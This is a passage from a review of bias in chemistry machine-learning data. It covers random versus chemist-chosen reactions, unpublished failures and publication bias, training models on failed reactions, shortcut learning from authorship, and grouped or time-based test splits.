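To find reactions on which the two models disagreed, Jia and colleagues then generated 10,000 random reactions on a computer for each of the 11 test amines and used both models to predict the outcomes. The models agreed on 81% of the reactions. In 94% of the disagreements, the random-data model predicted success.

For eight of the amines, the random-data model predicted successes that the human-data model did not. The reverse happened for only two amines, both among those eight. This gave ten groups of predictions, and the researchers ran the ten reactions with the least uncertain predictions in each group, 100 in total.

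The human-data model did better on the two amines for which both models had predictions to test. Its choices succeeded 16 times out of 20, compared with 12 out of 20 for the random-data model. The whole difference came from one amine, 1,4-dimethylpiperazine, for which the human-data model had eight successes and the random-data model had four, so the difference could easily be luck.

For the other six amines, only the random-data model had predictions to test. Of these 60 reactions, 26 (43%) succeeded, with at least one success for every amine. It is hard to tell how much the model helped, because the experiment had no control group of randomly chosen reactions for the same six amines. Among the 110 earlier test reactions, which no model had picked, 37% succeeded. In the first experiment, ten random reactions per amine produced at least one success for 38 of 55 amines. At that rate, random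 reactions would produce at least one success for all six amines about one time in nine.

The paper also reports that the success rate rose with the model's confidence, reaching 80%. The 80% figure seems to belong to the human-data model. In the supplementary counts from Jia and colleagues, exactly 20 reactions had a predicted probability of 1, and 16 of them succeeded, which matches the human-data model's results. A model that uses two neighbours and counts ties as failures predicts success only when both neighbours succeeded, so every success it predicts has a probability of 1. The other 80 reactions match the random-data model's total. Of these, 8 of the 30 with a predicted probability of 0.6 succeeded, as did 30 of the 50 with a predicted probability of 0.8.

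The follow-up shows that the random-data model can suggest workable reactions for amines where the human-data model suggested no additional ones. It doesn't show that a chemist who follows the random-data model will get more crystals per reaction.

### A random test set suits random training data

The 110 test reactions were also random, which gave the random training set an advantage. Jia and colleagues measured the distances between reactions and found that the random training reactions were generally closer to the test reactions than the chemists' were. They present this as a reason the random data generalises better, but it is also expected when the training and test reactions come from the same kind of random draw.

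Whether this makes the test unfair depends on what the model is for. A random test suits someone who wants to explore the whole feasible range, because it measures whether the model works at pH 3 as well as at pH 8. Predicting whether the next conventional reaction will work calls for a test on conventional reactions. The paper does not report one, and the model trained on human data might have done better on it.

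The two training sets differed in more than their pH and amine quantities. Every new reaction ran at 90 °C for 24 hours, while older reactions may have used other temperatures and times, according to the dataset's notes. Largely the same students ran the random training reactions and the test reactions, so any change in laboratory practice since the older experiments would have put the human-data model at a disadvantage. In a fairer comparison, chemists would have chosen a new set of reactions during the same months, and both models would have been tested on new random and chemist-chosen reactions.

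Connor Coley, a chemist at MIT, told Chemistry World that the researchers had arguably "traded one form of bias for another", since somebody had to specify the distributions for the random draws. He is right, and those distributions peaked at values taken from the literature. This probably made the contrast smaller, because it kept the random reactions closer to what chemists would have chosen. It also means that the experiment provides little evidence about conditions far from the usual recipe. The researchers varied only the amine, its quantity and the pH, and kept the other ingredients, temperature and heating time fixed.

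Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, raised a different objection in the same article. Crystal growth depends on quantities that vary smoothly, and Cronin did not see how the result would apply to something discontinuous, such as a new type of reaction. A random draw from all possible reaction types, or from all possible ideas for training a language model, is much harder to define than a random draw of pH values.

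In *Rolling the dice again*, Schrier and Norquist say they think random reactions are a better way to build a dataset than relying on people, though not the best way. When they study a new system, they now start by looking for the working limits of each variable and leave growing good crystals for later.

### Evidence from other kinds of chemistry

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest thing to one is a 2022 organic chemistry study that Bisht and colleagues describe. In one type of reaction, almost 45,000 of 75,600 published examples used the same reagent. When the researchers reproduced that skew in their training data, prediction error rose by about 30%. This is a cleaner test of choice bias in one respect, because the researchers introduced the skew deliberately instead of comparing two sets of experiments from different years.

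Random search did less well in an earlier experiment. *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) compared an active-learning algorithm, human experimenters and random search on a very large molybdenum compound. The algorithm covered about nine times as much of the range of crystallisation conditions as random search and about six times as much as the people, so the people covered about one and a half times as much as random search. ChemistryViews' *A Variety of Polyoxometalates* reports that 100 purely random experiments did not improve predictions of which conditions would give crystals.

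These results need not conflict with those of Jia and colleagues. The people in the Glasgow comparison were exploring alongside an algorithm, whereas the vanadium borate notebooks recorded three students' ordinary work over three years. People may explore fairly well when they set out to, even if they seldom explore in their routine work. Random search also does badly when few conditions work.

Later work by Schrier and Norquist's group shows how rare successful reaction conditions can be. Li, Najeeb and colleagues (2020), in *Robot-Accelerated Perovskite Investigation and Discovery*, used a robot to run 8,172 reactions on lead iodide perovskites, a class of solar-cell materials. The reactions combined lead iodide with 45 organic ions, at concentrations that software spread quasi-randomly over the feasible range. The robot found conditions that produced perovskite crystals for 19 of the ions,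 and two of the compounds were new. The share of the range that gave large crystals was 53% for one ion, 10% for another and 0.2% for a third. Ten random reactions would almost certainly produce at least one large crystal for the first ion, but would have about a 65% chance for the second and only about a 2% chance for the third. The ten reactions per amine that worked well for vanadium borates would be far too few for many perovskites.

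The perovskite data also gives reason to doubt that such models work well on new ingredients. The best model predicted outcomes with 87% accuracy when its training data included other reactions with the same ions. But adding data from the other ions did not measurably improve predictions for any of the six ions the researchers checked. In the vanadium borate experiment, the model trained on random data reached 79% accuracy on amines that were not in its training data, though with only 11 amines.

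The same group reported some progress on this problem two years later. In *Active meta-learning for predicting and selecting perovskite crystallization experiments*, Shekar, Nicholas and colleagues (2022) note that models with more detailed chemical information had achieved about 40% precision on new amines. This means that about 40% of the reactions they predicted would succeed did, compared with about 25% of reactions picked at random.

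None of this perovskite work includes a matching set of reactions chosen by chemists, so it extends the sampling method without retesting the original claim. Human choices also remain in the data, since the 45 organic ions were all the suitable iodides that one supplier sold. Hartono, Najeeb and colleagues (2022) addressed the choice of ingredients more directly in *Principled Exploration of Bipyridine and Terpyridine Additives*, where they used a selection method intended to combat bias and tested nine perovskite additives from a list of 29.

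The nearest equivalent in solid-state synthesis uses a fixed grid of conditions instead of random draws. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) tried to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions, whether or not those conditions suited the material, and kept the failures. They showed the language model GPT-5.6-Sol pairs of recipes for the same oxide and asked which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that learned from the human record can therefore be useful on experiments that nobody chose by precedent. Most of its success came from the firing temperatures, and its accuracy fell only to 68% when the researchers hid the identities of the material and its ingredients.

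## Unpublished failures: what is missing and what adding it changes

Both training sets in the vanadium borate experiment included failures, because the chemists had kept their notebooks and students had typed them in. Most chemistry models learn instead from papers and patents, which report few failures. Adding failures to the training data usually improves a model's predictions, most clearly when successes are scarce, but several of the reported gains are small. Counting the missing failures is harder, because it requires a list of everything researchers tried.

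### Counting the studies that nobody published

Social scientists have had such a list since 2002. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers submit proposals, other academics review them, and TESS runs the best ones. Its archive lists every experiment, whether or not anyone wrote about it.

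Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced what became of the 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers online, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found nothing. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise. They excluded seven experiments that appeared in book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not establish.

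| Result | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |

Researchers published 62% of the strong results and 21% of the null ones. Most of the difference arose before any editor saw a paper, since researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the results they did write up, publication rates were similar, at 59% for null results (10 of 17) and 64% for strong ones (56 of 87). Seventeen papers are too few to rule out a moderate preference among editors for strong results, and researchers may have written up only the null results they expected editors to like. But Franco and colleagues also cite a series of medical studies that found little or no editorial bias.

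Null results made up 9% of the 106 published experiments but 22% of all the experiments, while strong results made up 53% of those published but 41% overall. This distortion is smaller than one might expect with 79% of the null results missing. Other fields may well be worse, because TESS requires samples large enough to detect an effect, which makes its null results unusually informative, and researchers who worked to win a place have more reason than most to publish whatever they find.

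Franco and colleagues also looked at emails from 26 researchers who had gotten null results and not written them up. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result was unpublishable, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published support for their original hypotheses using smaller and less representative samples, so readers of the literature see a positive result but not the null result from the better experiment.

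### Why chemists leave failures out

Nobody seems to have made an equivalent count for chemistry. A failed reaction is usually just one attempt on the way to a recipe, whereas a null result in a survey experiment answers the question the researchers asked. If a publishable recipe takes 10 to 30 attempts, as experimentalists told Wenhao Sun, each published success has 9 to 29 failures behind it, and no journal would want a paper about each of them.

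There is less evidence about why chemists leave failures unpublished than about why social scientists do. In Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments*, the chemist Felix Strieth-Kalthoff blames attitudes: "We have this image that failed experiments are bad experiments." That is one researcher's impression. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, suggest some reasons that apply to any science. Because there are many more ways to fail than to succeed, people see little value in any one failure. Writing it up also takes time away from other work, and a missing effect is hard to interpret.

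Patents, like papers, underreport failures. Many models that predict chemical reactions were trained on a large collection of US patents. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes this collection as a record of what companies disclosed, with too many successes, few failures and sometimes incomplete procedures.

### Learning from old notebooks

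The best-known attempt to add failures back into the data came from the group that later ran the vanadium borate experiment. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016) studied vanadium selenites, which are crystals of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of their laboratory's work. Many had failed, so nobody had digitised them before.

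The group trained a model on these reactions and used it to recommend conditions for new amines. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the recommended reactions succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists, and that the model did equally well on amines less similar to those in its training data.

This result compares a model with chemists. People often cite it as proof that failures are valuable, but showing that would require comparing models trained with and without failures. The model might have beaten the chemists for other reasons, such as being able to use many variables at once. A later talk by the group, *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, offers more direct evidence. It reports that leaving out the failed reactions made models overconfident, as one would expect when the training data contain hardly any failures. Neither result shows how many of the failures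 the model needed, or whether a few hundred would have worked nearly as well.

### Taking failures out of organic chemistry data

Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, made the more direct comparison by starting with good data and damaging it. Their models predicted yield, the amount of product a reaction gives as a percentage of the maximum possible. As noted earlier, copying chemists' preference for one reagent raised the prediction error by about 30%. The researchers also tried adding experimental error, shrinking the dataset and removing low yields.

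Removing low yields from the training data harmed predictions the most, and experimental error harmed them the least. Bisht and colleagues report that when the training data had the same distribution of yields as the published literature, the correlation between predicted and actual yields fell from 0.78 to 0.49, and the drop was larger with smaller training sets.

The researchers also trained models on published reactions, using between 37,000 and 190,000 for each of four reaction types. None was useful. Their correlations were below 0.5, and their average errors were 15% or more, compared with about 5% for models trained on systematically varied experiments. So removing the failures from good data made a model about as poor as one trained on published reactions, although the two tests used different data.

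Adding a few thousand varied examples improved the predictions substantially, and Bisht and colleagues conclude that a small number of failures or near-failures can be worth more than 100,000 similar successes. The similarity of the successes matters as much as the failures in that comparison, because varied examples correct choice bias as well as reporting bias. The result therefore doesn't show how many failures a model needs.

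### Guessing which reactions failed

Most old notebooks will never reach a database. In *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026) therefore tried to infer the missing failures by computer. They tested the idea on screening experiments, in which chemists run many combinations of ingredients and record every result. One dataset had 3,955 reactions, and they counted any yield above 20% as a success.

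They kept some of the successes as the "published" reactions and put the rest of the data into a pool with the outcomes hidden. They then moved a few published successes into the pool as "spies" and trained a model to tell published reactions from pooled ones. The spies' scores showed how a hidden success tends to score, so any reaction that scored lower than nearly all the spies had probably failed. The method found 66% of the hidden failures, and 91% of the reactions it labelled as failures had failed.

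This is a good result, but it depends on an assumption that chemists' habits violate. Let *x* stand for the details of a reaction. The method assumes that every successful reaction has the same chance, *c*, of appearing in the literature:

P(published | *x*) = *c* × P(works | *x*)

If *c* is constant, reactions that resemble the published ones are also the most likely to work. Boser and colleagues built their test so that *c* was constant. In the real literature, *c* is high for popular conditions and low for unpopular ones. The laboratory that ran 90 reactions at pH 8 and 10 at other values, with the same success rate everywhere, would publish few reactions away from pH 8. The method would therefore tend to label untried reactions at those other values as failures. In a model's training data, those labels would look like evidence against conditions that chemists had simply neglected.

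Boser and colleagues recognise that chemists' choices also skew the literature, but they argue that most unreported reactions would fail because successes are extremely rare among random combinations of chemicals. This may be true of two molecules picked at random from a catalogue, but it is not true of the choices a chemist makes within a working recipe, since 37% of the random test reactions for vanadium borates succeeded.

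### Training language models on failures

Failures are also hard to use in training language models, because these models normally learn by imitating examples, and a model should not imitate a failure. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a score for each answer guides its training. They started with a language model trained on about 400,000 patent examples to predict reaction products. They then trained a simple classifier to separate successful reactions from failed ones, and used its output to score the language model's predictions.

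The main test used a narrow family of reactions, such as brominations, for which researchers can list the correct product and the plausible wrong ones. The "failures" were wrong products generated by software, not observed in a laboratory. A model trained by reinforcement learning on 22 successes and 748 failures predicted the right product 58.6% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the 22 successes reached 54.9%, which the researchers described as no better than the starting model. The difference between the two methods is about six of the 164 test reactions.

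With 220 successes and the same 748 failures, fine-tuning on the successes alone now did better, reaching 68.5% against 63.2% for reinforcement learning. The 198 additional successes improved fine-tuning by nearly 14 percentage points, whereas the 748 failures had given reinforcement learning a lead of less than four points with only 22 successes. A chemist who can get more successes should prefer them to more failures, at least for this task.

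The advantage of using failures therefore disappeared somewhere between 22 and 220 successes. Bisht and colleagues describe this as a ratio, with the turning point between 3.4 and 34 failures per success. The 9 to 29 failures behind a typical published recipe fall inside that range, but Toniato and colleagues tested no ratios between its two ends. The ratio may also be the wrong measure. Both tests used the same number of failures, so the advantage may depend only on whether the model has enough successes to learn from.

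Toniato and colleagues also used real screening data, counting any yield above 1% as a success. When successes were scarce, the model's top ten predictions included the correct answer for 44.1% of the test reactions with reinforcement learning and 42.7% with fine-tuning. With all the available successes, the figures were 89.1% and 87.7%. So on real data, the benefit of reinforcement learning was small, about 1.4 percentage points, but it did not reverse as successes became plentiful.

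The kind of failure may explain why. If a reaction gives an unexpected product, a model can learn where its predictions go wrong. If the intended product simply doesn't appear, the record often doesn't show whether the ingredients reacted at all. Screening data consists mostly of this less informative kind. Of 130 products that formed in high yield, only nine had a low-yield counterpart from the same starting materials. A database of failures would be more useful if chemists also recorded what each failed reaction produced, if anything.

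Computer-generated failures are much easier to collect in bulk. *FREA* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can recognise feasible reactions, describes a model trained on 800,000 pairs, each made up of a recorded reaction and a generated alternative that the model learned to rank lower. The model's average AUC across four sources of test reactions was 75.2%, compared with 71.4% for a copy trained only on the recorded reactions. The starting model scored 72.8%, so part of the gap is because the extra training on successes made the copy worse. Each figure comes from a single training run.

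A complete record does not guarantee a good model either. *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction* (Bustillo and Rodrigues, 2023) discusses a model that predicted yields well on screening data but surprisingly poorly on a drug company's historical records. Screening experiments repeat a few types of reaction under standard conditions. Company notebooks probably contain plenty of failures, but they likely cover many more types of reaction, with little data on each.

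### Testing the null result gap

Written as a formula, the null result gap that Chauhan proposes is

Δ = P(presented as positive | published) − P(holds up | published)

For psychology, the gap was 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. It mostly measures false positives, which are claims that journals published as successes but that later did not hold up. Despite its name, it does not measure how many null results are missing, because both terms are shares of the published hypotheses. Two fields with identical published papers would have the same gap even if one had ten unpublished failures and the other had ten thousand.

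Publishing more failures shrinks the gap between the share of papers that report success and the share whose reported success holds up, but it doesn't remove any false claims. Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which 92 report success, and 36 of those successes hold up. Journals then publish another 100 papers, each correctly reporting that some other hypothesis failed. The share reporting success falls to 46% and the share whose success holds up falls to 18%, so the gap halves from 56 to 28 percentage points. The field still has all 56 false claims. The new papers would help an agent estimate how often ideas in the field work, but would not help it decide whether to believe any of the original 92.

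The two figures for psychology also have different origins. The 0.36 is the share of 100 studies whose results a large replication project reproduced. Chauhan introduces the 0.92 with an "if" and gives no source. A failed replication is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the replication itself may have gone wrong. Chauhan asks readers to treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems fair.

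False positives are still a danger for an agent that relies on the literature. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that people use up their self-control. An agent that read only the earlier papers would find many supporting experiments and might propose new treatments based on them. It would miss a 2016 replication across many laboratories that found little evidence of the effect. To avoid this mistake, the agent would need that particular replication, and unrelated null results would not help, however many it had.

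Chauhan's claim that AI systems amplify the gap by a factor of 2.18 is much weaker. Chauhan got this figure by multiplying assumed factors for retrieval, text generation and automated review. For retrieval, Chauhan cites Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published, but that loss happens before publication, so search engines don't cause it. Chauhan also cites more relevant evidence that authors often leave negative findings out of their abstracts, which makes those findings harder to retrieve. For automated review, Chauhan cites evidence that language models rate longer answers and those shown first more highly, but neither bias obviously favours positive findings.

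Chauhan also tries smaller multipliers and still gets factors of 1.52 and 1.33. This is a weak check, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so no choice of values could show a system correcting the bias.

The paper also uses one symbol for two quantities, first the product of the multipliers (2.18) and then that product times the gap (0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22). The second number cannot be a null result gap, since the difference between two shares is never more than 1. Chauhan calls it an index and not a probability, and reads it as a sign that the system has little pressure left to take failures into account. But the formula gives 1 no special meaning, so there is no reason to read 1.22 that way.

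Chauhan proposes experiments to measure the multipliers but did not test any AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as having confirmed that the gap biases current AI systems. Chauhan warns that AI systems may turn guesses into accepted facts by citing one another, and this citation is an example of people doing the same.

### Getting failures on record

The simplest remedy is a public database. After the vanadium selenite work, the Haverford College group put its reactions online, hoping other scientists would add their own, as Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions*. There seem to be no published figures on how many did. The Open Reaction Database provides a standard format for results from both benchtop and automated experiments, but *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From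 Reaction Prediction to Automation* notes that open datasets of this kind are still smaller and less uniform than companies' private archives.

Voluntary databases depend on work that most TESS researchers with null results did not do. Payment might help, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that failures are hard to sell, because a company that advertises that a certain molecule failed as a catalyst has already given away most of what a buyer wanted to know. They propose a market, so far only a design, in which laboratories would list their experiments in a registry in coded form. An agent could find out that someone had already tried its experiment, and then pay to see the result. They warn that people might run worthless experiments to collect fees, or report false failures to put rivals off a promising idea. To discourage this, they would require each laboratory to put down a deposit,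 which it would lose if an audit found its entry false.

Automatic logging avoids the problem of motivation, since nobody has to decide whether a failure is worth typing in. In *Rolling the dice again*, Schrier and Norquist describe ESCALATE, software that records the plan and outcome of each experiment. They have used it with their own perovskite robot and a system at MIT, and have shown that it can also handle reactions done by hand.

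Robots can also produce failures on purpose. Lab Manager's *Intuition and Failure Are Valuable Ingredients in Chemistry* describes a team under Berend Smit that used a robot to collect failed syntheses of HKUST-1, a well-known porous crystal. The robot could vary nine conditions and run about 30 reactions a day. With ten settings for each condition, there would be a billion combinations, and running them all would take about 91,000 years. Someone still has to choose which reactions to run, so a laboratory that logs every result removes reporting bias but may keep all of its bias in choosing experiments.

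Bisht and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to make AI research agents register each hypothesis in a public repository before they run any simulation or laboratory test. Registration is compulsory for clinical trials but much less common elsewhere, largely because it means extra work. An agent would need only one automated request. The main benefit is that the registry would list work that agents started and never reported, as the TESS archive did for survey experiments. Nobody has yet shown that laboratories would take part.

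However, registering hypotheses does not make their results available. Franco and colleagues argue that registration needs to come with incentives to write up null findings, such as respected journals that accept them or penalties from funders. Getting agents to report failures may be easier than getting people to do so. Agents can write up a failure quickly and cheaply, as Tomašev and colleagues note, and their designers can give them equal credit for negative results. This would address the lack of time that led some TESS researchers to move on, but it would not by itself give anyone else a reason to read the results.

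### When the experiment went wrong

An obvious objection to all these schemes is that a recorded failure may be due more to how the experiment was done than to the reaction itself. Tomašev and colleagues mention impure ingredients, contamination, drifting instruments and mistakes in method as possible causes. Successes in chemistry are less prone to this problem, because a crystal identified by X-rays certainly formed, even if nobody can make it again.

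How much this matters depends on how often laboratories spoil their experiments. Suppose that 40% of untried reactions would work if done properly, and that a laboratory spoils one in five of those. A single recorded failure then lowers the chance that the reaction works from 40% to 12%, and a second failure in an independent laboratory lowers it to 3%. If laboratories spoil half of the reactions that should work, the figures are 25% and 14%, so even a careless laboratory's failures carry some information, but not enough to rule a reaction out. A second failure adds no information if both experiments used the same contaminated bottle.

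Recording the conditions of a failed reaction also helps. Walters and colleagues, for example, treated each of the Berkeley robot's failures only as a lower limit on the temperature at which the reaction begins. That limit remains true even if a later chemist gets the reaction to work at a higher temperature, whereas a database entry that just says "failed" would be misleading.

Agents may give too much weight to the failures they read about. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which records of failed attempts sped up agents' progress by steering them away from dead ends, but could also keep them from returning to ideas that might have worked under slightly different conditions. A fuller record could therefore narrow an agent's search, particularly if the failures cluster around experiments people already preferred to run.

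## Whether trained models learn chemistry or chemists' habits

Models that predict heating times from published recipes may have learned chemists' work schedules instead of how solids react. This would be shortcut learning, in which a model predicts accurately by using something correlated with the answer, such as who made a compound, instead of what causes the answer. Several groups have tested directly for shortcuts and found that a compound's structure can often be used to identify who made it, and that models do much worse on unfamiliar papers than in their usual tests. There is less evidence that models rely on recognising particular chemists. Most of this work concerns small models that predict a single property. These models are not agents, though an AI research agent might use one as a tool.

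### Predicting a property from a guess at the author

*Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) compared two ways of predicting a material's properties, such as a solar cell's efficiency. An ordinary model predicts the property directly from a description of the material's chemistry. An indirect model uses the same description to guess the authors, journal and year of the paper that reported the material, then predicts the property from those guesses alone. If the indirect model does as well, the ordinary model's accuracy doesn't show that it learned chemistry, because guessing the source would have been enough. Relying on such indirect cues is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners.

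Such a shortcut is plausible because laboratories specialise and fields improve. The efficiency of perovskite solar cells has risen from 3.8% to more than 26%, so anyone who can tell an early cell from a late one can roughly guess its efficiency.

Jablonka tried the test on five properties. The indirect model picked out the most efficient 10% of perovskite cells with an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.899 for the ordinary model. Another task was to pick out the 10% of metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals of metal atoms linked by organic molecules) that best withstand heat. Here the indirect model scored 0.901 and the ordinary model 0.923.

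The effect was weaker for two other properties. The indirect model predicted whether a framework survives the removal of its solvent with an accuracy of 0.655, better than guessing but worse than the ordinary model. Its error in predicting the colour of light that certain display molecules emit was between the ordinary model's error and that of always predicting the average. There was no effect for battery capacity, where the indirect model did no better than always predicting the average, even though this dataset was by far the largest, with 33,701 entries.

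### Why an accuracy of 0.90 can mean nothing

The two strongest results look less impressive when compared with a program that always answers "no" when asked whether a material is in the top 10%. That program is right about 90% of the time, and neither perovskite model was more accurate. For heat resistance, the indirect model was no more accurate either, while the ordinary model did slightly better. Every model looks good against Jablonka's baseline because that baseline answers "yes" at random 10% of the time, which gives an accuracy of only about 82%.

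A model that has learned something can also score 0.90. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 materials belong to the top group. A model that picks 100 materials and gets half of them right would be very useful to a chemist, but its accuracy is 0.90, the same as that of the model that always answers "no".

Jablonka also reports other measures and acknowledges that the effect for heat resistance shrinks or disappears under some of them. The same happens when the models predict a framework's decomposition temperature instead of sorting frameworks into two groups. The perovskite result depends on the choice of measure too. The effect for solvents is smaller but more convincing, because the indirect model beat simple baselines on every measure and came close to the ordinary model on some, such as precision.

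### Chemists' style in drug data

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) ran a similar test on drug research. From ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how compounds act on proteins, they selected the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and 600 molecules each. They trained a classifier to identify a molecule's authors from its structure, and tested it on molecules whose core structures did not appear in the training data. Its first guess was right for 27% of the molecules, and one of its top five was right for 60%. Guessing by how often each author appears would have been right 0.03% and 0.15% of the time. The classifier did best on Carrie Haskell-Luevano, who makes unusual ring-shaped molecules, ranking her first for 75.5% of her test molecules.

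Blevins and Quigley then trained a model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Its only inputs were the protein's identity and the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities. It had an AUC of 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model given the molecule's structure and 0.517 for one given only its weight. The gap between the author-based and structure-based models was wider on average precision, which gives more weight to the top-ranked molecules. The author-based model scored 0.399, the structure-based model 0.430 and random guessing 0.249.

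They conclude that a model can predict much of this activity by learning which chemists work on which proteins. But an AUC of 0.656 is low, so the author probabilities only matched a weak model. A stronger model might have learned chemistry that the author probabilities do not capture.

The author probabilities also contain a lot of structural information. When Blevins and Quigley used them to reconstruct individual structural features of a molecule, the median AUC was about 0.9. They take this as a sign that published drug molecules follow a narrow range of styles. It could equally mean that the author-based model was predicting activity from chemical structure, with the author probabilities serving as a compressed description of the molecule. One way to check would be to sort the molecules into 1,815 groups by structure, ignoring the authors, and see whether guesses at a molecule's group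 predict activity as well as guesses at its author.

Jablonka's study has the same weakness but partly addresses it. For the display molecules, Jablonka also gave the model the real authors, journals and years, and its error was about the same as with the guesses. A real author's name does not describe an individual molecule, so authorship itself seems informative in that dataset.

Blevins and Quigley have a commercial interest in the question because their company, Leash Bio, which is profiled in Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*, trains models on its own screening data instead of published results. Leash's data also shows that removing chemists' habits is not enough to make a model learn chemistry. The company assembled 133 million molecules from combinations of building blocks, tested them against three proteins, released the results,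 and held an open competition to predict which molecules bind. The winning entry did about as well as chance on molecules made from entirely new building blocks.

### Copying the most popular conditions

In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) asked whether models can choose reaction conditions better than a simpler baseline that always picks the most popular ones. Their data came from 16,748 published Suzuki–Miyaura couplings involving heterocycles, which are rings containing atoms other than carbon. They sorted the bases into seven classes and the solvents into six, then trained neural networks to predict which classes the chemists had used.

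Always choosing carbonates, the most common class of base, was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the best network. For solvents, always choosing the most common class was right 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best network. Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not do significantly better than popularity. This is fair for the bases, but it understates the network's lead of 22 percentage points for the solvents. That lead falls to about six points when each method can name three classes, but this is an easy test because there are only six classes.

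A deeper problem with the comparison is that it counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the chemist used, even if something else would have worked better. A network could beat the popularity baseline either by learning which molecules need which solvents or by learning which solvents the laboratories that study those molecules keep in stock.

Beker and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They found 316 pairs of published reactions with the same starting materials but different conditions, in which one yield was clearly higher. Two existing models picked the better conditions in 51.3% and 47.0% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, and a third did so in 35.4%. The more popular conditions gave the higher yield in only 43.7% of the pairs. This may be because chemists are more likely to publish a reaction under new conditions when they improve on the usual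 ones, which would make these pairs unusually hard for any model that favours common conditions. Even so, the models seem to have learned which conditions chemists tend to use and very little about which ones give higher yields.

Training the networks on yields did not help. Their predictions were off by about 16 percentage points on average, about the same error as always predicting the average published yield of 77%. Reporting bias is probably part of the reason.

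### When a shortcut is good enough

A shortcut can still be useful when the new cases resemble the old ones. Jablonka accepts that models that rely on shortcuts are legitimate to use, provided nobody presents their accuracy as evidence of chemical understanding. According to Owl Posting, a model that has mostly learned past chemists' preferences may be enough for a company that wants a close variant of an existing drug. Precedent also helps in choosing reaction conditions. The system in *HiRes* (2026) predicted solvents and reagents better when it could also look up similar past reactions.

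The difficulty comes when new compounds differ from the training data. On published compounds, the well-known model Boltz-2 scored 0.755 at predicting which molecules bind to a protein, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.577 on compounds from Leash's own collection, which the company had picked to have nothing in common with Boltz-2's training data. Leash's model scored 0.703 on the published compounds and 0.761 on those from its collection. Leash ran these tests itself, but the pattern is what one would expect if each model works best on familiar chemistry.

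An AI research agent that uses such a model to find new materials needs the model to work on unfamiliar materials. If the model has learned to recognise the work of successful laboratories, it will give high scores to materials that resemble what those laboratories already make, and the agent's search will narrow.

### Testing on new laboratories and later years

Researchers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of the data. A paper that reports 20 similar reactions will then have some in the training set and some in the test set. A grouped split avoids this by keeping everything from one paper, author or institution in the same set. A time split trains the model on earlier work and tests it on later work. If a model depends on recognising its sources, its accuracy should be lower with these splits than with a random one.

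In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on patents to predict the product of a reaction. The top prediction was right 65% of the time when the test reactions were chosen at random, 58% when they came from documents not in the training data, and 55% when they came from authors not in the training data. But the molecules in the stricter tests were also less like those in the training data, so the drop reflects both the loss of any clues about the author and the difficulty of unfamiliar chemistry.

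Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, went further with the Perovskite Database, an archive of solar cells. (Jablonka's perovskite data came from a later database based on this one.) The archive does not record laboratories, so Han and Zhou traced the institution behind nearly 95% of its 4,683 publications. They found that 62% of the 23,620 cells they kept had the same description as at least one other cell. When they repeated the test behind the best published result, a lookup table that copied the efficiency of cells with the same description had an average error of 2.934 percentage points, compared with 2.936 for the published model.

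They then tested 13 models on increasingly strict splits. The errors here are in percentage points of efficiency:

| What the split keeps apart | Error if always predicting the median | Error of the best model | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 3.77 | 1.97 | 48% |
| Identical cells | 3.79 | 2.40 | 37% |
| Publications | 3.70 | 2.83 | 23% |
| Institutions | 3.72 | 2.91 | 22% |
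| Earlier and later years | 4.56 | 3.19 | 30% |

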